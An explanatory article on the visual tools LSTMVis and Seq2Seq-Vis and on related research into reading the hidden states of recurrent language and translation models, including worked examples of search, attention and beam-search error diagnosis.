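# LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis: visual tools for inspecting the hidden states of recurrent networks

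## Recurrent networks and the first readable cells, 2015

LSTMVis (2016) and Seq2Seq-Vis (2018) are interactive visual tools for inspecting the internal states of recurrent neural networks, which were then commonly used for translation and other language tasks. Hendrik Strobelt, Sebastian Gehrmann, Alexander Rush and colleagues built both. LSTMVis lets a user select a phrase and search for other passages that put the network into a similar state. Seq2Seq-Vis lets a user trace a mistranslation back through the stages of a translation model and try out a correction. Recurrent networks are hard to inspect because they store their record of the text as a long list of unlabeled numbers. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li at Stanford showed that a person could interpret at least a few of those numbers.

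### How a recurrent language model works

A language model predicts the next symbol of a text, either a word or a single character, from the symbols before it. A recurrent network (RNN) does this by reading one symbol at a time and carrying a vector (a list of numbers), called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The notation below comes from *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016).

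At step $t$ the network converts the current word $w_t$ into a word vector $x_t$, using a table that is either fixed in advance or learned along with everything else. It then combines this vector with the hidden state from the step before:

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

In the simplest recurrent network this function is $\tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t)$. The network multiplies each vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds the results, and squashes every coordinate to between −1 and 1. The same weights serve at every step. Finally the network turns the new hidden state into a probability for each word in its vocabulary:

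$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

The expression in brackets gives one score per word. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. The model can use the earlier text only through $h_t$, which is why people want to inspect it.

Karpathy's widely read blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) works through the example of a network learning the string "hello" with a vocabulary of four letters. After reading "h", the untrained network assigns a score of 1.0 to "h", 2.2 to "e", −3.0 to "l" and 4.1 to "o". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of roughly 4, 12.5, 0.1 and 84 per cent, so the correct letter, "e", gets a low probability. The usual measure of this error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm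 of the probability assigned to the correct symbol (here about 2.08). Training computes the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and moves the weights a little that way. The example also shows why the network needs a hidden state. The correct prediction after the first "l" is another "l", but after the second it is "o". The input is the same both times, so the network can distinguish the two cases only by its hidden state.

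### The LSTM and its two vectors

Simple recurrent networks have difficulty linking words that are far apart. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" has to agree with the distant "flights" even though the singular "airline" is closer. One reason for the difficulty is that the same vector has to support the current prediction and preserve information for later ones. The other is that, to learn a link between two distant words, training has to send the gradient back through every step between them, and the repeated multiplications tend to shrink it toward zero.

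Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this. It keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside the hidden state:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
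$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Each $U$ and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ maps a number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each stored value is kept. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new values, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of each one is added to the store. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the store appears in the hidden state. For each coordinate, a forget gate of 0 erases the old value, while a forget gate of 1 with an input gate of 0 leaves it unchanged.

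The cell state stores information, and the hidden state is the part of it that the output gate exposes at a given step. The prediction and the next step's gates depend on the hidden state, so a value can stay in the cell state for many steps without affecting either until the output gate opens. Olah (2015), in *Understanding LSTM Networks*, compares the cell state to a conveyor belt along which information can travel unchanged. The addition in the fifth equation also helps training, because gradients pass back through a sum without shrinking as long as the forget gate stays open.

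A unit is one coordinate of either vector. Terminology varies in the literature. Karpathy uses "cells" and "neurons", while Strobelt and colleagues use "hidden state" for a single coordinate and, for simplicity, for cell states as well.

A sequence-to-sequence translation model has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the translation from them. In the earliest versions, the decoder received only the encoder's last hidden state, so one vector had to represent the whole sentence. Attention removes that bottleneck. For each output word, the model scores every encoder state for relevance, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and passes the weighted average of the states to the decoder. Jurafsky and Martin trace the central idea to Alex Graves's 2013 work on handwriting; Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues then named it and applied it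 to translation.

### Reading single units

By 2015 it was easy to write by hand the weights that would make one LSTM unit track whether the text was inside a quotation. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, tested whether ordinary training on ordinary text would produce such weights. They trained networks on characters instead of words, using two texts chosen for their contrast. These were Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3,258,246 characters of nearly plain English) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6,206,996 characters, full of brackets, comments and indentation). They compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with one to three layers and several sizes. The largest single-layer LSTM had 512 units and about 1.3 million weights. Networks with two layers performed better than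 those with one, and both LSTMs and GRUs performed clearly better than simple recurrent networks.

To inspect a single unit, they ran a trained LSTM over text outside its training data and coloured each character by the unit's value, $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. They then examined the coloured text by eye.

Some of the pages were easy to interpret. One unit started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the next line break, so it worked as a counter of line length. This would help the model predict line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in *War and Peace*. (Researchers later studied the same line-counting problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger language model of a different design.) Another unit switched on inside quotations. In the models of Linux code, one unit was active within the parentheses after an "if", others were active inside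 strings or comments, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. Karpathy also shows units from a model of Wikipedia, including one that was active inside web addresses and one that was active between the double square brackets of Wikipedia's links. The latter switched on only once the second bracket had appeared, so Karpathy guessed that some other unit was counting the brackets.

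The quotation unit was surprising because it kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back over only 100. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, explains that the network reads 100 characters, adjusts its weights, and continues from the same place in the text with its state intact, but the training procedure discards the record of how that state was computed. The state can therefore carry information forward past the 100-character mark, but gradients cannot flow back past it. If the model fails to predict a closing quotation mark 230 characters after the opening one, no gradient reaches the opening mark to correct what the network stored there. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the unit first formed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalised to longer ones.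 They did not test this directly, but it is natural to expect, since a rule such as "switch on at the opening mark and stay on until the closing one" contains no length limit.

Another of their measurements fits that account. Over the first three passes through the training data, they compared the LSTM's predictions with those of small networks that saw only the last one, two, three or four characters. The LSTM's predictions resembled each small network's in turn, from one character to four, so it appears to learn short dependencies before long ones.

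Holding a value for 230 steps requires a forget gate that stays open. Karpathy and colleagues called a gate saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. They found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time and none that stayed near zero, so every unit made some use of its past. No output gate was permanently open or shut. In the first layer, the gates mostly stayed at intermediate values, which the researchers could not explain. However, the 0.9 threshold is loose for judging long memory, because a gate fixed at exactly 0.9 would leave only about a third of a stored value after ten characters unless the input gate kept renewing it.

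### Did the networks really use distant text?

A legible unit is more interesting if the model's predictions also depend on distant text. To test whether they do, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character using only counts of what followed the previous 20 characters. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network, a three-layer GRU, had a loss of 1.077, the best LSTM 1.082 and the 20-gram model 1.195. If the losses are natural logarithms, the GRU gave the correct character a typical probability of about 34 per cent and the 20-gram model about 30 per cent. On the Linux code, an LSTM had a loss of 0.84, against 0.889 for the 20-gram model. The 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest recurrent network 11 megabytes.

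The researchers rightly called this weak evidence of memory beyond 20 characters. Their count-based model stopped improving on *War and Peace* at about seven characters of context, and its method for handling rare sequences was developed for modeling words. The recurrent network may have done better partly because it used nearby text more effectively.

The closing brace in the Linux code is a sharper test, because its opening brace can be anywhere from a few characters to several hundred back. When the two braces were within 20 characters of each other, the LSTM predicted the closing brace only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters, then slowly declined. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, the workshop version of the paper, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2016) describe the advantage as roughly constant after 60 characters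 and suggest that the LSTM may have trouble with longer spans. In either case, the network used text well outside the 20-character window. The LSTM was also markedly better than the 20-gram model at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, a task that a line-length counter would help with.

Most of its mistakes had little to do with long-range structure. The best LSTM erred on 42 per cent of the test text, where an error means that it gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. Simple count-based models using at most nine characters of context would have correctly predicted 18 per cent of the characters it missed. Another 37 per cent of the errors came just after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, where the model has to predict the start of a new word. The LSTM was also poor at reusing what it had just read. If it failed to predict the letters of "Mary" once, it nearly always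 failed in the same way when the name came up again. Making the model larger mainly reduced short-range errors, which accounted for 36,000 of the roughly 44,000 errors removed by going from about 50,000 weights to 26 times as many.

### How much was readable, and what the pictures left open

Karpathy and colleagues wrote only that "multiple" interpretable units exist. Karpathy gives the only figure for their share in the blog post, where he estimates about 5 per cent and says that a large portion of units did nothing interpretable. In a layer of 512, 5 per cent would be around 26 units. He doesn't explain what counted as interpretable or how he made the count, so the figure is best taken as an informed impression. He also called some of his own readings "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state spreads its information over many units. If so, pictures of single units will miss much of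 what the network stores.

It is also unclear whether the model relies on the units that look meaningful. The line-length unit's activation falls as the line goes on, and the model predicts line breaks well, but this is a correlation. The output might depend on other units that carry the same count. Testing this requires an intervention, such as setting the quotation unit to its "outside" value halfway through a quotation and checking whether the model still predicts a closing mark. The 2015 work includes no such experiment.

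To find a readable cell, someone had to go through the units one at a time, and would notice only the patterns that stood out in the passage on the screen. The published pictures were static, so a reader who suspected that a unit tracked something other than quotations could not call up more text to check. LSTMVis reverses the procedure, so the user starts from a phrase and the tool finds the units that are active across it.

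## LSTMVis: searching for patterns in hidden states, 2016–2017

Karpathy's pictures showed one unit at a time, but LSTMVis works with sets of units, because some information may appear only across several units together. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a search in two steps. The user selects a phrase, and the tool picks out the units that stay active throughout it. The tool then searches a large text for other passages in which many of the same units stay active. If those passages are alike, for instance all noun phrases, the user has a hypothesis about what the units store.

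LSTMVis needs only a file with one vector per word, so it works with any layer of any recurrent network, and with hidden states, cell states or gates. The team found cell states the easiest to work with.

### The plot

The upper half of the screen is a line chart with the words of the text along the horizontal axis. Each line shows one unit's value after the network has read each word. A layer of 650 units produces 650 overlapping lines, which are hard to read until the user filters them.

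The team built seven interactive prototypes during development. An early one used a heatmap, then the standard visualisation, with a row for each unit, a column for each word and a colour for each value. Heatmaps become unwieldy as the number of units grows, and people read values less accurately from colour than from position. A heatmap also encourages viewers to see patterns across neighbouring rows, although the order of the units is arbitrary.

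To filter the lines in the first line charts, the user had to set a range of values separately at every word. This was tedious for a long phrase and drew attention away from the text. The team replaced these controls with a single threshold and let the user select directly on the words.

### Selecting a phrase

The user drags across a phrase and sets a threshold $\ell$, which appears as a dashed red line across the chart. The tool calls a unit "on" at a word if its value there is at least $\ell$, and keeps the units that are on at every word of the phrase:

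$$S_1 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for every word } t \text{ in the phrase}\}$$

Here is an example with five units, a phrase of two words and $\ell = 0.3$.

| Unit | Value at first word | Value at second word | In $S_1$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | no |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes |
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | no |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.4 | yes |

So $S_1 = \{1, 3, 5\}$. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would leave only unit 3.

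The user can also require the units to be off just before the phrase, just after it, or both. In one illustration, Strobelt and colleagues select "a little prince" and exclude units already on at the preceding "of" or still on at the following full stop. Without this filter, a unit that is on nearly all the time would turn up in almost every selection. Bars under the words show what share of the selected units is on at each position, so the user can often see other occurrences of the pattern nearby before running a search.

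### Matching it to other passages

For each candidate passage, from word $a$ to word $b$, the tool applies the same test:

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

LSTMVis ranks passages by the size of $S_1 \cap S_2$, the number of selected units that are also on throughout the passage. It breaks ties by choosing the passage with the smaller $S_1 \cup S_2$, which has fewer extra units on, and then the longer passage. If the user required units to be off before the original phrase, $S_2$ includes only units that are also off just before the passage.

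With $S_1 = \{1, 3, 5\}$, three candidate passages would rank as follows.

| Units on throughout the passage | Size of $S_1 \cap S_2$ | Size of $S_1 \cup S_2$ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 5} | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Extra units affect the ranking only when passages tie. A passage with units 1, 3 and 5 on, along with 300 others, would still rank above one with only units 1 and 3 on.

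The tie-breaks also help keep fragments out of the results. A unit that is on throughout a five-word passage is on in every part of it, so any fragment shares at least as many units with the selection as the whole passage does. If they share the same number, the fragment has at least as many extra units on, and the whole passage ranks higher. A fragment can still rank higher if it shares more units, so the tool shows a histogram of match lengths, which the user can click to keep only matches of one length.

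A text of a million words contains about 500 billion passages, too many to score, so the tool first discards those in which too few of the selected units are on. To do this quickly, it stores only where each unit's stretches above the threshold begin and end.

The lower half of the screen lists the top 50 matches, with shading to show how many selected units are on at each word. The tool can also display user-supplied annotations next to the matches, such as each word's part of speech. If the matches correspond to one of the annotations, the user has a possible explanation for the pattern.

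### What a single threshold leaves out

Unit 4 in the example holds a large negative value through both words, but the tool does not select it. Setting $\ell$ below zero would not help, because the tool would then select nearly every unit. Yet a network can store information in negative values as easily as in positive ones. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found two units that carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject to its verb, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Both store this information as a negative value, so a search for high values in the cell state would miss them. Since LSTMVis accepts any series of vectors, a user could find such units by loading a second copy of the states with the signs reversed.

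The method also depends on individual units carrying meaning. Suppose a network marked noun phrases by raising fifty units by 0.05 each. The output layer could easily detect this change because it computes weighted sums of units, but the change would be too small to push most of the units over a threshold of 0.3. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which gives some reason to expect single units to be meaningful, but how far this holds has to be tested in each network.

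### The case studies

Strobelt and colleagues first checked the tool on an artificial language whose structure they knew completely. It consists of parentheses nested up to four deep, with random runs of digits that give the current depth. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. Even the unfiltered chart showed most units changing value at the parentheses. When they selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, several units stayed on, and the same units were on at other places nested four deep. One of those places was an empty pair of parentheses, which suggests that the units were not simply responding to the digit.

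For real language, the researchers trained a model with two layers of 650 units on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text that linguists have annotated by hand. The model learned only to predict the next word and never saw the annotations. When the researchers selected "a very marked improvement", the matches they show were all noun phrases, varying in length and first word. When they selected "has invited" without requiring the units to switch off afterwards, the tool returned the beginnings of other verb phrases.

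They then computed $S_1$ outside the tool for every noun phrase and verb phrase of more than one word in the annotated part of the text. They plotted the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Noun phrases and verb phrases fall largely into separate regions of the plot, although it was based only on which units were on, not their exact values.

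This plot is better evidence than a list of 50 matches because it covers all the phrases. But it doesn't give the proportion of phrases that the on-off patterns would sort correctly, as a classification score would. It also doesn't show how much of the separation comes from the words themselves. Noun phrases often start with "the" or "a" and verb phrases with "has" or "will", so an untrained network might partly separate them too.

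The version the team presented in 2017 added a case from genomics, in which a user examined a model and found faults in two of its layers. The user then knew which parts needed attention.

For the last case study, the team collected 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and trained an LSTM to predict the next chord. In this model, single units were often easy to interpret. One switched on at the start of a common four-chord progression (I–V–vi–IV, familiar from "Don't Stop Believin'") and off when it resolved. Other units did the same for a 1950s progression and for the opening of Pachelbel's Canon.

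In text, by contrast, they found few single units with a clear meaning, and those tracked quotes, brackets or commas. Quotes and brackets were also among Karpathy's best examples. They are unusual in text because explicit symbols mark where they start and stop, and a model only has to remember whether it is inside or outside them. The chord progressions are similarly regular. The readable units found in 2015 may therefore reflect how quotation marks and brackets work more than how networks store language in general.

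Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis and is meant to provide clues. One reason is that the user sees only the matches. If all 50 are noun phrases, those units may still be off in thousands of other noun phrases. The user also chooses the phrase and can adjust the threshold until the results look consistent. Even a perfect match between a set of units and a type of phrase would not show that the model uses those units to make its predictions.

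Lakretz and colleagues tested that last point for their two units. They studied a language model that also had two layers of 650 units, and set each unit to zero in turn. With sentences like "the boys near the car greet", the full model preferred the correct verb form 92 per cent of the time. Without the plural unit, it did so 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. For sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", removing the singular unit reduced accuracy from 87 to 54 per cent.

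When the subject and verb were next to each other, or were separated only by adverbs like "probably", removing any single unit did little harm. The researchers could also read the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words after the subject. In this model, a single readable unit carried the information over long distances, while many units shared it over short ones. LSTMVis cannot switch units off, so it could not have produced this result.

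### From the first version to the second

The team released the first version in June 2016, with Bernd Huber as a co-author. Strobelt, Gehrmann, Hanspeter Pfister and Rush presented a later version, which Huber did not co-author, at IEEE VIS in Phoenix in October 2017. The search changed little, but the new version added tracks of annotations beneath the main chart. The first version had shown annotations only beside the matches.

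Strobelt and colleagues intended LSTMVis for "architects", who design new kinds of network, and "trainers", who apply existing designs to a field they know well. They left to future work simpler views for "end users", who work with the finished model.

About 5,600 people visited the tool's website in the first week, and the site had 19,500 page views in 300 days. About 10 per cent of users tried the demo. On the code-sharing site GitHub, around 400 people starred the project and more than 95 made their own copies of the code. In the journal version, Strobelt and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers had "great interest" in the tool.

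That is a fair description for such a specialised tool, but the figures measure only interest, not whether the tool helped anyone reach a correct conclusion about a model that they would otherwise have missed. Testing that would require comparing people who had the tool with people who did not. The outside projects that Strobelt and colleagues list are more informative, although there are few of them. One group used LSTMVis to examine a network trained on records of business processes, and another used it in a study of vague language in website privacy policies.

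### Would an overview have been better?

LSTMVis starts from a phrase that the user chooses, so it can't show patterns that nobody thinks to look for. Strobelt and colleagues defended this choice by saying that global overviews of the hidden states had revealed little. Ming, Cao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology took the opposite approach with RNNVis, which they presented one day before LSTMVis at the same conference. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), they argued that a chart with one line per unit does not scale to hundreds or thousands of units. The LSTMVis team also reported difficulties above 500 units and moved away from line charts in its next tool.

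RNNVis begins by measuring how each unit responds to each word. For a word $w$ that occurs $N_w$ times in the text, it averages the change in the state when the network reads that word:

$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

For an LSTM it uses the cell state instead. This produces a table of words against units, and a clustering algorithm groups both at once, matching each group of units with the words that affect it most. The display shows each group of units as a grid of small squares, called a memory chip, and each group of words as a word cloud. It can handle 20 clusters and 2,000 units. Unlike LSTMVis, it also keeps the sign of each response. In a small LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but in opposite directions.

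The overview did reveal a problem in the team's second case study, a network with 50 units that labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The cloud of negative words was missing obvious ones such as "bad" and "worst". An expert working with the team suspected that the model handled negative reviews poorly, and the training data turned out to have about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent. Counting the labels would have exposed the imbalance more quickly, but nobody had thought to do so before seeing the word cloud.

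This overview loses detail because it averages over contexts. A unit that stays active through a quotation changes when the quotation opens and closes but hardly at all in between, so its average response reveals little about the span. RNNVis is better suited to finding which words affect which units, while LSTMVis is better suited to finding what information a group of units retains across a phrase.

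Later researchers learned more from overviews when they stopped plotting individual units. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied PCA to the hidden states of networks that classify reviews. The lines for individual units looked inscrutable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. Words like "amazing" pushed the state one way along the main direction, words like "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. The network was more or less keeping a running tally of sentiment, and the researchers found much the same mechanism in four types of recurrent network.

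*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) used a similar approach on networks that sort users' requests by purpose. On a balanced dataset, the states ended up in a separate cluster for each purpose. The paper lists LSTMVis among the unit-level studies that "often fail to provide a comprehensive interpretation" of a network.

That criticism is reasonable, but the successful overviews come from easier cases. A network that sorts reviews into two classes needs to store very little information, so two or three directions can describe most of what it does. A language model has to predict the next word from thousands of possibilities, and the information it needs to store changes from one sentence to the next. There may be no simple overview of such a model, so searching from a chosen phrase is a sensible way to begin.

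## Seq2Seq-Vis: finding the source of a translation error, 2018

LSTMVis helps a user find what a network's states have in common across many passages. A developer who has just seen a bad translation instead needs to find which part of the model caused the error in that one sentence. One such error led to a wrongful arrest in 2017, when a translation system rendered "good morning" as "attack them". Strobelt told VentureBeat in 2018 that debugging older translation software was like using a phone book, since a developer could look up the rule behind an error and fix it. Neural models have no such rules to look up, and the team wanted another way to trace errors.

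In *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (2018), Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues divide a translation model into five stages and let the user examine each one. LSTMVis reads a file of stored vectors, whereas Seq2Seq-Vis runs a live model, so the user can change something and see the new translation. The team built the tool on OpenNMT, an open-source translation toolkit.

### The five stages

Take a source sentence $x_1,\dots,x_S$ and the part of its translation produced so far, $y_1,\dots,y_t$.

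1. **Encode.** The encoder turns the source words into vectors $x'_1,\dots,x'_S$, one per word. Each vector also reflects the words on either side.
2. **Decode.** The decoder turns the translated words into vectors $y'_1,\dots,y'_t$. Each of these reflects only the words up to that point.
3. **Attend.** The relevance score of each encoder vector is its dot product with the current decoder vector, which gives these attention weights:
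$$a_{s,t} = \frac{\exp(x'_s \cdot y'_t)}{\sum_{r}\exp(x'_r \cdot y'_t)}$$
4. **Predict.** The model combines $y'_t$ with the weighted average of the encoder vectors and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
5. **Search.** A search procedure uses these probabilities to put together a whole sentence.

The search is necessary because the most likely next word can lead to a poor sentence. For instance, a model might choose "an" when the only good next words start with a consonant. Scoring every possible sentence is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe.

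Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps $K$ partial translations, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and keeps the $K$ best results. It repeats this until the surviving translations have ended, then returns the one with the highest score. In the basic version, the score is the sum of the log probabilities of the words:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

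A short workshop paper, *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), groups the possible faults into three types. In a representation error, the encoder or decoder misrepresents a word in its context. In an alignment error, the attention falls on the wrong source word. In a decoding error, the prediction stage gives poor probabilities or the search drops the correct solution.

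| Stage | What the tool displays | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Training sentences with similar encoder vectors | Representation |
| Decode | Training sentences with similar decoder vectors | Representation |
| Attend | Lines joining source and translated words, thicker for larger weights | Alignment |
| Predict | The likeliest next words at each position, with bars for their probabilities | Decoding |
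| Search | A tree of the partial translations that the search kept | Decoding |

### Looking up similar states

The tool helps the user interpret an encoder or decoder vector by listing training sentences that produced similar vectors. The team ran the model in advance on 50,000 sentences from its training data, stored the vectors and indexed them for fast search. When the user selects a vector, the tool finds the twenty stored vectors that have the largest dot products with it. It lists their sentences and translations, with the matching word in red.

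The user can also move the red highlight one word to the left or right. This is useful for decoder vectors, which the model uses to predict the next word. The user can look at the words that follow the matches to see what the model might predict from the decoder vector at "gets".

LSTMVis counts units above a threshold, while Seq2Seq-Vis compares whole vectors at a single position. Small and negative values therefore also affect the comparison, and the user has no threshold to adjust. But the list of matches doesn't show which units produced them or how long those units hold their values.

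The tool always returns twenty neighbours, even if none of them is very close. Strobelt and colleagues tried adding small histograms showing how close the neighbours were, but these varied little and did not help anyone form a hypothesis. The tool also stores only a sample of 50,000 training sentences, which is little more than 1 per cent of the 3.96 million sentence pairs used to train the largest translation model in the paper. A training sentence that produces a similar vector did not necessarily cause the model's decision. Showing that it did would require retraining the model without the sentence, or at least estimating the effect of removing it.

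The team also considered LSTMVis-style line charts of the hidden states along the source and translated words, but domain scientists rejected these as too noisy. The final design instead places the hidden-state vectors on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar vectors close together as far as possible. It joins the vectors of each sentence into a path and shows their neighbours as dots. Long paths are hard to follow, so a row of small pictures shows the part of the map around each word.

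### The missing word "dunkel"

The paper's main example is the last line of a book by the German writer Jörg Fauser: "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" ("The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets"). A model trained on a small German–English dataset translated it as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets," which leaves out "dunkel" (dark). Strobelt and colleagues describe how an analyst would go through the five stages to find out why.

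She starts with the encoder. Most neighbours of the vector for "dunkel" are other uses of the same word or variations on it, so the encoder seems to have represented it properly. A few neighbours are unrelated, including the fragment "db", which may point to flaws in the training data.

She then examines the decoder, whose vectors at "gets" and "streets" lie close together on the map and share neighbours. When she moves the highlight one word to the right, she finds "dark", "darker" and "darkness". The decoder therefore seems ready to produce the missing word at either position, and the word would make sense in English in both.

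The attention also looks right. When the model chooses the word after "gets", a thick line connects that position to "dunkel". (The reliability of attention weights as explanations later became a matter of dispute, to which *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) contributed.)

In the prediction stage, the analyst finds that "to" is slightly more probable than "dark". She expects beam search to correct such a small local mistake, because "dark" should lead to a better sentence overall. But the search tree contains no branch with "dark".

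Finally, she clicks on "dark" in the list of predictions. This starts a prefix decode, in which the tool holds the words up to and including "dark" fixed and beam search completes the sentence, producing the correct translation. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause was a search error, and that a larger $K$ would probably have kept "dark" among the candidates.

### Was it a search error?

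*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, distinguishes search errors, in which the decoder fails to find the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The "dunkel" example is a search error only if the correct translation has a higher total score than the one the model returned. Strobelt and colleagues say it does, but the text of their paper gives no totals.

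The successful prefix decode does not settle the question. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, both translations have the same words up to "gets", so only the probabilities after that point matter.

| Continuation after "gets" | Probability of next word | Probability of the rest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the streets" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| "dark in the streets", if the rest is likely | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.228 |
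| "dark in the streets", if the rest is less likely | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.171 |

If the product is 0.228, the correct sentence scores higher, and the search caused the error by dropping it. If the product is 0.171, the model gives the wrong sentence a higher score, and even a perfect search would reject the correct one. Forcing "dark" could produce the right translation in either case, because the search then compares only sentences that contain it. The experiment therefore shows that the model can continue correctly from "dark", but not that the search caused the error.

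The near tie supports part of the diagnosis. The running totals for "gets to" and "gets dark" differ only by the small gap between the scores of "to" and "dark", so the beam's cutoff must have fallen within that gap. A slightly larger $K$ would probably have kept "dark" for at least one more step. Whether "dark" would have made it into the final translation depends on the rest of the sentence.

The correct version might not have won, because it is one word longer and every extra word adds another negative number to the total. Stahlberg and Byrne measured how strongly this can favour short outputs by using an exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The search abandons a partial translation once its score falls below that of the best complete translation found so far, which is safe because adding words can only lower the score.

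For an LSTM model, ordinary beam search missed the translation with the highest model score for 58.4 per cent of the sentences. But for 47.7 per cent, that translation was empty. The study's main model, a transformer (a newer design without recurrence), behaved similarly. With a beam of 10, it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. But with exact search, which makes no search errors, it scored only 2.1.

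Search errors in the strict sense are therefore common, and many of them are helpful. Very narrow beams do some harm. Keeping only one partial translation reduced the transformer's score to 29.3. But in the review's tests, quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then declined as the translations became too short. Many systems adjust scores for length to counter this. Increasing $K$ might have fixed the "dunkel" sentence, but it does not reliably prevent lost words.

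One could easily settle the question for a single sentence by forcing the model through both translations, adding up the log probabilities of each, and applying whatever length adjustment the search uses. Without those totals, "decoding error" is the safer diagnosis, because in the workshop paper that category covers both bad probabilities and a bad search.

Even that may place the fault too precisely, since Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the stages are hard to separate. Because "to" and "dark" were so close, slightly more attention to "dunkel" or a slightly different decoder vector might have reversed their order. The neighbour lists are more useful for ruling out gross failures, such as an encoder that confuses "dunkel" with an unrelated word, than for showing that a stage works as well as it should.

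### Changing words and attention

Besides clicking on a predicted word, the user of Seq2Seq-Vis can type a new source sentence or a new beginning for the translation. To make a small change to the source, the user clicks on a word and chooses a replacement from a cloud of words with similar word vectors. The tool translates the altered sentence and overlays most of the results on the original display for comparison.

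The user can also change the attention weights. For example, a model that converts dates splits attention between an 8 and a 9 when it produces the last digits of a year. The user selects the output position, clicks repeatedly on the preferred input digit to give it more weight, and runs the model again with the new weights.

Strobelt and colleagues credit an earlier prototype for their beam search and attention controls. That prototype, described in *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017), let users expand discarded branches of the search tree and adjust attention with sliders. In one example, about a bass player's "highly distinctive tone", the model favoured a Korean word for tone of voice when most of the attention was on "highly" and "tone", but switched to the word for timbre when the attention was moved to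 "distinctive". Lee and colleagues treated the recurrent network as a black box, so Seq2Seq-Vis's main addition was to combine such controls with the neighbour lookup.

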